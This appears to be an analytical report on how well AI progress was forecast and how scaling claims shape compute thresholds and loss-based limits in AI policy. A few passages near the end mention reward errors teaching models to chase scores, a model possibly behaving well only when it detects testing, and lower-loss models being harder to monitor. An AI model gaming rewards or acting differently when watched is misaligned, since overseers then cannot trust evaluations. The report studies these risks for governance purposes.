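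LEAP also described a scenario of slow progress to 2030, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave this scenario a 28% chance. By November 2026, AI had exceeded what the scenario describes in mathematics, though the scenario also covers other areas, including robots and novels.

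The 28% comes from a question that asked what *percentage of panellists* would choose each scenario in 2030. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, an online announcement of the project, objected that its summary presented these answers as probabilities. Someone could be certain that 28% of the panel will choose "slow progress" while giving no chance that a majority will.

OpenAI's loss then began to fall quickly again in early 2026, so anyone who had concluded that pretraining was finished was also wrong. A forecaster relying only on loss would have underestimated progress in 2025 and probably overestimated the speed-up in 2026, since capabilities indexes showed no matching break in trend.

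### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known predictions from AI companies failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as a success, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were recent claims by company leaders. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

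Five predictions are too few for a success rate to mean much, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Other claims can't be judged yet. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which leaves another year. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. By that standard, the leaders were often wrong about dates but right about what was coming, which is a better record than that of the researchers who said 2054.

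None of the failed predictions came with a scaling formula that would let anyone trace the error to a particular curve. Company leaders also have reasons besides scaling curves to sound optimistic, such as attracting investors and staff.

GPT-4.5 is a better test of expectations based on compute, because it was larger than OpenAI's other models of the time. Its loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's. The Chinchilla formula predicts that using ten times the compute at Gopher's scale would lower total loss by less than 4%. The comparison is rough, because the two figures are for different text and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute. Still, someone who knew the formula would have expected a small drop in loss, and could have been disappointed only if they had assumed it would bring a large gain in ability.

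GPT-4.5 was a real improvement on GPT-4o, but it arrived when reasoning models were improving faster.

Someone who expected GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4 because of a much better pretraining run would have been right about the improvement but wrong about the reason, since even GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4. The correct prediction would have reinforced their mistaken explanation. No one appears to have published a numerical forecast of GPT-4.5's or GPT-5's abilities based on compute alone, so the size of any error is unknown.

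The AI Digest survey also included an overestimate of the score on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. Some had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, so faulty tests may partly explain the shortfall.

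### Did loose language cause the misses?

The predicted stall in AI progress is the best candidate for a forecasting error caused by loose use of "scaling". If a forecaster uses the word to mean only pretraining in the evidence but all of AI in the conclusion, they can infer a slowdown in AI from a slowdown in pretraining without arguing for that step. A forecaster who kept the two meanings separate would have had to consider what reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning could add.

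Yet the general pattern is hard to explain by loose claims about scaling. The most prominent ones came from companies selling AI and should have led forecasters to overestimate the pace of progress, but the surveyed forecasts mostly underestimated it. Superforecasters were already underestimating AI in 2022, two years before the headlines about scaling laws breaking down, so loose sceptical claims can't have started this tendency, though they may have made it worse in 2024 and 2025.

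Other explanations have more direct support.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did not beat the trend rule either. But these results cover all 38 questions with known outcomes, many of which were about things that change slowly. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. So they were not cautious about technology in general, and anyone who attributes their AI forecasts to caution about extrapolating would need to explain why that caution applied to AI.

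Todd blames many of his wrong forecasts on assuming a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. LEAP's forecasts for the time horizon fit this explanation well. The panel started from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, with a little over eight months left in the year.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | 3.4 hours |
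| 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate from November 2026) | 7.6 hours |

The first row matches the median expert's forecast. The experts may not have made this calculation, but they were forecasting as if the faster trend had ended. Todd forecast 6 hours, close to the second row, and in October he considered his forecast on track.

Their longer-term forecast was even slower. The median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would get there by September 2027. A return to the old trend therefore can't explain the forecast. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown, or doubted that models could keep reaching 80% reliability as tasks got longer.

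Todd also says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by their ratio works only when they are low, since a score of 60% cannot double. Comparing the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, works for high scores too. Both of Todd's steps roughly double the odds, and so does a step from 60% to 75%.

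FrontierMath scores can be used to test such forecasts. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the last figure that LEAP showed its panel. A forecaster could have extended that rise as a straight line or as steady growth in the odds of a correct answer.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 50% | 77% |
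| Steady growth in the odds | 77% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Median LEAP expert | 31% | not asked | 55% |
| Outcome | 40.7% | 94% | not yet known |

Neither method was reliable, since extrapolating the score in a straight line worked well for 2025 and badly for 2026, and extrapolating the odds did the reverse. But the experts' forecast for 2027 is below both lines. Merely mistaking an S-shaped curve for a straight line would have given a forecast of 77%. The experts who wrote that the fastest progress was over expected the curve to flatten at a score of about 20 or 30%, well before it had to.

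The AI Digest forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost perfectly. About half a year later, LEAP's experts made a forecast that was 10 points too low. The AI Digest group had seen a score of 24%, which followed the announcement of o3, while LEAP showed its experts Epoch AI's own measurement of 19%. The lower starting figure could account for about half of the difference between the two forecasts.

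Outdated figures matter even more for revenue. The AI Digest survey gave $4.7 billion as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by 3.4 gives $22 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the forecast's error.

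A bad starting figure can hide an error in the opposite direction. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. LEAP had given its panel a starting value of 2%, so the panel expected AI use to double in about a year. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised their estimates, and the middle of their new range was 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, AI use grew by only 40%, so the forecasters overestimated its growth even though their forecast for the end of 2025 was too low.

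None of these explanations has to account for every miss. The misses are also related, because RL for reasoning raised scores in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity at about the same time. A forecaster who failed to anticipate this change would have missed on many questions, and counting each miss as separate evidence of poor judgement would exaggerate the error.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

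Comparing people who believe in scaling laws with people who don't would not show how scaling claims affect forecast accuracy, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about equally accurate.

An experiment would work better. The organisers of a panel such as LEAP could ask everyone to forecast the same benchmark for the same date, and randomly assign what each person sees before forecasting.

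| Possible cause | Half of the panel sees | The other half sees |
|---|---|---|
| Loose language | "Scaling laws are breaking down" | The same news, with the input, the output and the range stated |
| Returning to an older trend | Results since 2019 | Results since 2024 |
| Misreading curves | Scores on an ordinary axis | The odds on a logarithmic axis |
| Poor starting figures | A score from several months ago | The latest score |

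The organisers would make each of the four choices separately for every person, so that they could use the whole panel to test each cause. They would also need an optimistic version of the loose wording, such as "a new scaling law has emerged". If loose language matters, forecasts should go up in this version and down in the other.

Researchers could measure forecasters' caution by comparing each forecast with a mechanical extension of the trend line on the chart that the person saw, and by asking the same people about a technology other than AI. Forecasters who predict below the extended line only for AI have a specific doubt about AI, while those who do so for both technologies are reluctant to extrapolate in general.

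LEAP has enough respondents to detect a substantial effect of loose wording on forecasts. In its first survey, the middle half of the experts' FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2027 ran from 41% to 70%. Given that spread, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points between two groups formed by splitting 277 experts in half. Members of the public disagreed less about FrontierMath in that survey, and 1,022 of them answered the second, a large enough sample to reveal a difference of about 3 points. If loose wording had an effect too small for these samples to detect, it could hardly be a main cause of misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

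A cheaper study could use responses LEAP has already collected. By November 2025, its participants had written 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. Readers who didn't know the outcomes could mark which explanations apply a claim about pretraining to AI as a whole, and researchers could then check whether those forecasts had larger errors than the others. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who reason loosely about scaling may also reason loosely about other things.

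Researchers could follow the same people over time to see whose reasoning changed and whether their accuracy improved. At least 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the one from spring 2026, which would make this possible. Todd says his own forecasts improved after he corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025. He had relied too much on the old trend and misread logarithmic curves. He corrected both at about the same time, so we can't tell from his record which correction helped.

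## How do scaling claims shape AI policy?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers use such thresholds because they want to single out risky AI models before anyone knows what the models can do, and a developer can calculate training compute in advance.

The two usual thresholds for training compute are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. About 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at full speed for a year, perform 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this much computation costs around $7 million, and that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. They used an optimistic rental price and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

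| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Main effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers had to notify the government and share safety test results |
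| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Took effect in January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (export rules) | 10^26 | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 | Exporters would have needed a licence to send some models' parameters abroad |

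### Why compute stands in for risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, justifies this by calling training compute "a relevant approximation for model capabilities", without naming a scaling curve or giving a formula. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

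Heim and Koessler connect training compute to risk in three steps: compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Only the link between compute and loss is a scaling law in the strict sense. The link between loss and capability is unreliable for individual tasks, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

A chain of imperfect correlations weakens quickly. Suppose each of the three correlations linking compute to risk is 0.8, and each quantity affects only the next one. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk even though they defend its use.

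They also write, correctly, that the proxy "hinges on the validity of scaling laws", but valid scaling laws are not enough to make it reliable. A scaling law describes one training recipe, while a legal threshold also applies to recipes invented later. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the threshold may no longer pick out the same models, even if the scaling law for each method is accurate.

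Deciding which computation to count is also a problem. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because the scaling laws covered nothing else and fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Reinforcement learning (RL) has since become a much larger part of training, so leaving it out would miss a major source of ability. But no scaling law relates the *sum* of pretraining and RL compute to anything. The EU's broader definition is better for catching capable models but has less scientific support.

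### A first filter or a poor guide?

Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted". A developer can make a model more capable with little extra training compute, for example by letting it reason for longer or training it on a stronger model's answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

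Heim and Koessler accept much of this but think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They want a threshold to act as an initial filter, with further tests on any model that crosses it to determine which safety measures it needs. They compare this to American environmental rules, under which regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

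Compute works well as a regulatory threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. It is also roughly proportional to cost, so small companies and universities mostly avoid the paperwork. Other measures, such as capability tests, reflect risk more directly, but they require a finished model.

This largely answers Hooker's objection, because a crude filter is acceptable if the models it flags only face extra tests and reports. However, flagging a harmless model wastes some time and money, which is less serious than missing a dangerous one and never examining it more closely.

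Over time, a fixed compute threshold can capture more ordinary models and also miss more of the capable ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators have reason to raise the thresholds because many of these models will be ordinary by then, but also to lower them because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The European Commission can at least change its threshold without a vote of the full Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out.

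### Leading models below the line

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. These models therefore fall below the American thresholds. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes RL, so Anthropic did not get below the thresholds by leaving out later training.

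This is the clearest evidence so far that 10^26 is too high for a filter. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. A regulator relying on 10^26 may therefore catch the strongest Claude models while missing others that were the best available when they came out.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more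 efficiently than they do.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han found in small experiments with public methods, it would offset about three and a half years. Either way, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would extend the rules to more small developers.

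Kaplan went further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. He still considers compute vital, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it, but he thinks the total compute used in one training run is no longer a good guide to what the resulting model can do.

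### Compute that arrives after training

Training thresholds also ignore the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none imposes any duty tied to inference. Yet with longer reasoning or repeated attempts, a model below a threshold can perform as well as models above it.

Adding inference to the total wouldn't fix this. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10 million tokens for one very hard job uses 2 × 10^18 operations. That is a five-millionth of 10^25 operations, so even a dangerous job would barely change the count. The total inference for all users would be large, but it would mostly measure how popular the model is.

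Ord discussed a related difficulty in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses a model and not just on the model itself. He suggested that regulators might keep 10^26 for pretraining and add a smaller threshold for some other systems, which would make sense for models designed to reason at length. He also noted that the problem has a limit, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well.

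Regulators could instead monitor how models are used. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a determined state that runs the model itself, and they don't work well for models that people run on their own computers. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen, much as Heim and Koessler proposed.

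### Thresholds that prohibit

Some proposals for international agreements rely much more heavily on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name specific thresholds. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The strictest would also require licences or monitoring from 10^22.

A ban relies on a stronger claim than a filter does, because it prevents dangerous models only if nobody can train one below the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Anthropic's disclosure supports that argument, since a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed all the Claude models that McCandlish described. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to get under, but with sixfold annual efficiency gains, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would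 take less than 10^24 in about two and a half years.

That calculation assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the ban, but they might not. Researchers need compute for their experiments, so an agreement that also limited total computing power would slow the algorithmic progress that makes its thresholds less effective.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such plan, called Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to make use of them. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody is watching could become dangerous sooner.

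### Limits based on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something closer to ability. In his post of 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. They would then set the next limit.

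A limit on loss accounts for algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses, because a better algorithm lets a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, and a low loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for these reasons, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

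Such a limit could take effect quickly. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model from November had reached a log-perplexity of 0.732. At the rate METR estimated for 2026, OpenAI would need about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window for new capabilities.

But developers can't simply agree on a single loss limit. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's own test, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's. An unadjusted lower limit of 0.70 would have banned every Claude model and allowed OpenAI's newest one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, attributes the gap to Anthropic's use of more tokens per word, and the two companies also tested on different code. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting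 for tokens was not hard. They are right about the tokens, but a fair comparison would also require a shared test text that no developer had trained on.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan supports the aim of pacing AI development but sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

It misses what RL adds. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Developers could also game it easily. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Each can raise the measured loss without making the final product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing by raising it. Making a model look weaker on a capabilities index is harder, because the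 developer has to either sell a worse product or lie about the scores.

Davidmanheim thinks loss would be harder to game than most alternatives, although he agrees that deliberately spoiling the result on a particular dataset would be easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, sides with Kaplan. A capabilities index has a similar weakness if a developer doesn't try hard to get its model's best score, so this objection is partly an argument for outside testing, whichever measure is used.

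Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more intensive RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, he gave the misalignment scores (lower is better) of four Claude models given the same later training. The scores fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

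This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to realise it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during tests. The comparison also leaves out the case he is worried about, a small model with much more RL. Models with lower loss are also harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan concedes this but thinks the monitoring models will improve as well.

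### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Ivanov used his estimate for open-weight models to work out how much a limit on loss could slow progress. At a fixed loss, the models' scores had risen 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, so a limit could at most halve the pace. A year's worth of progress would then take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months given the estimate's error range of 35% to 75%.

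Progress might slow by less than half, because developers who could no longer lower their loss would put more effort into RL and longer reasoning. Ivanov also did not account for developers raising their loss artificially. He doesn't think the estimate makes the proposal a bad one, since halving the pace would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing.

The estimate also shows that a fixed loss limit would become outdated, much as a compute threshold does. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index keep rising by about 7 points a year among models with the same loss, a loss that is safe in 2027 may not be safe in 2029. Developers would have to tighten the limit or limit something else as well.

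Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that laboratories could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman makes the same point and would prefer to cap compute or delay the use of new models.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. According to 机器之心, these are a capabilities index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the share of that research that still involves people. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, because the models most likely to accelerate research are often unreleased. He also supports a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research, to leave time for testing.

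This package is closer to the danger than either compute or loss, but it's harder to write into law. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that metrics more closely related to risk are usually harder to measure. A regulator can use a cloud company's records to check how many operations were run, but needs expert judgement to decide how much an AI has accelerated research. A sensible arrangement would use compute to decide which companies need inspectors, and the other metrics to make decisions about particular models.

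### Which policies need which curve?

Official documents often use training compute to support conclusions that need a different kind of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned, states that ten times the compute brings predictable gains, but the best-tested scaling curve supports this only for loss. The AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10^26 training operations for export licences, which makes sense only if the models worth protecting are above it.

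The table separates the policies that depend on a close link between training compute and ability from those that don't.

| Policy or argument | What it needs to be true | What its supporters point to | If training compute is a poor guide to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties above a threshold | Most dangerous models use a lot of training compute | Compute as an approximation of capability | Still useful, with a lower line and other tests |
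| Ban on training runs above a threshold | No dangerous model needs less | Compute as a proxy for risk | Fails |
| Export licences for models above 10^26 FLOP | The models worth protecting use more than that | A fixed amount of training compute | Mostly fails |
| Export controls on chips | A country with more chips makes faster progress overall | Compute as a main input to AI | Stands |
| Limit on pretraining loss | A given loss keeps roughly the same meaning over time | OpenAI's chart of loss against date | Stands, but RL weakens it |
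| Very large spending on data centres | Extra compute brings gains worth more than they cost | Altman's claim of predictable gains from any amount of money | Depends on what customers will pay |
| Urgency in preparing for advanced AI | Ability keeps rising quickly | Time trends and scaling laws | Stands |

Export controls on a model's parameters require knowing which models matter, and a threshold of 10^26 training operations is now a poor way to identify them. Controls on chips limit all the computing a country's developers can do, including experiments, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, so they can work even if no single training run is very large. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called compute a good means of governing AI for reasons that don't depend on any one threshold, although it warned that better hardware and software would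 make many such measures less effective over time.

The case for urgency is stronger without the term "scaling law". It depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a certain date, and METR's time horizons are more direct evidence for that than a loss curve. If better algorithms are behind much of the recent progress, governments may have less time than a forecast based only on new data centres implies, because algorithms can improve without new power stations.
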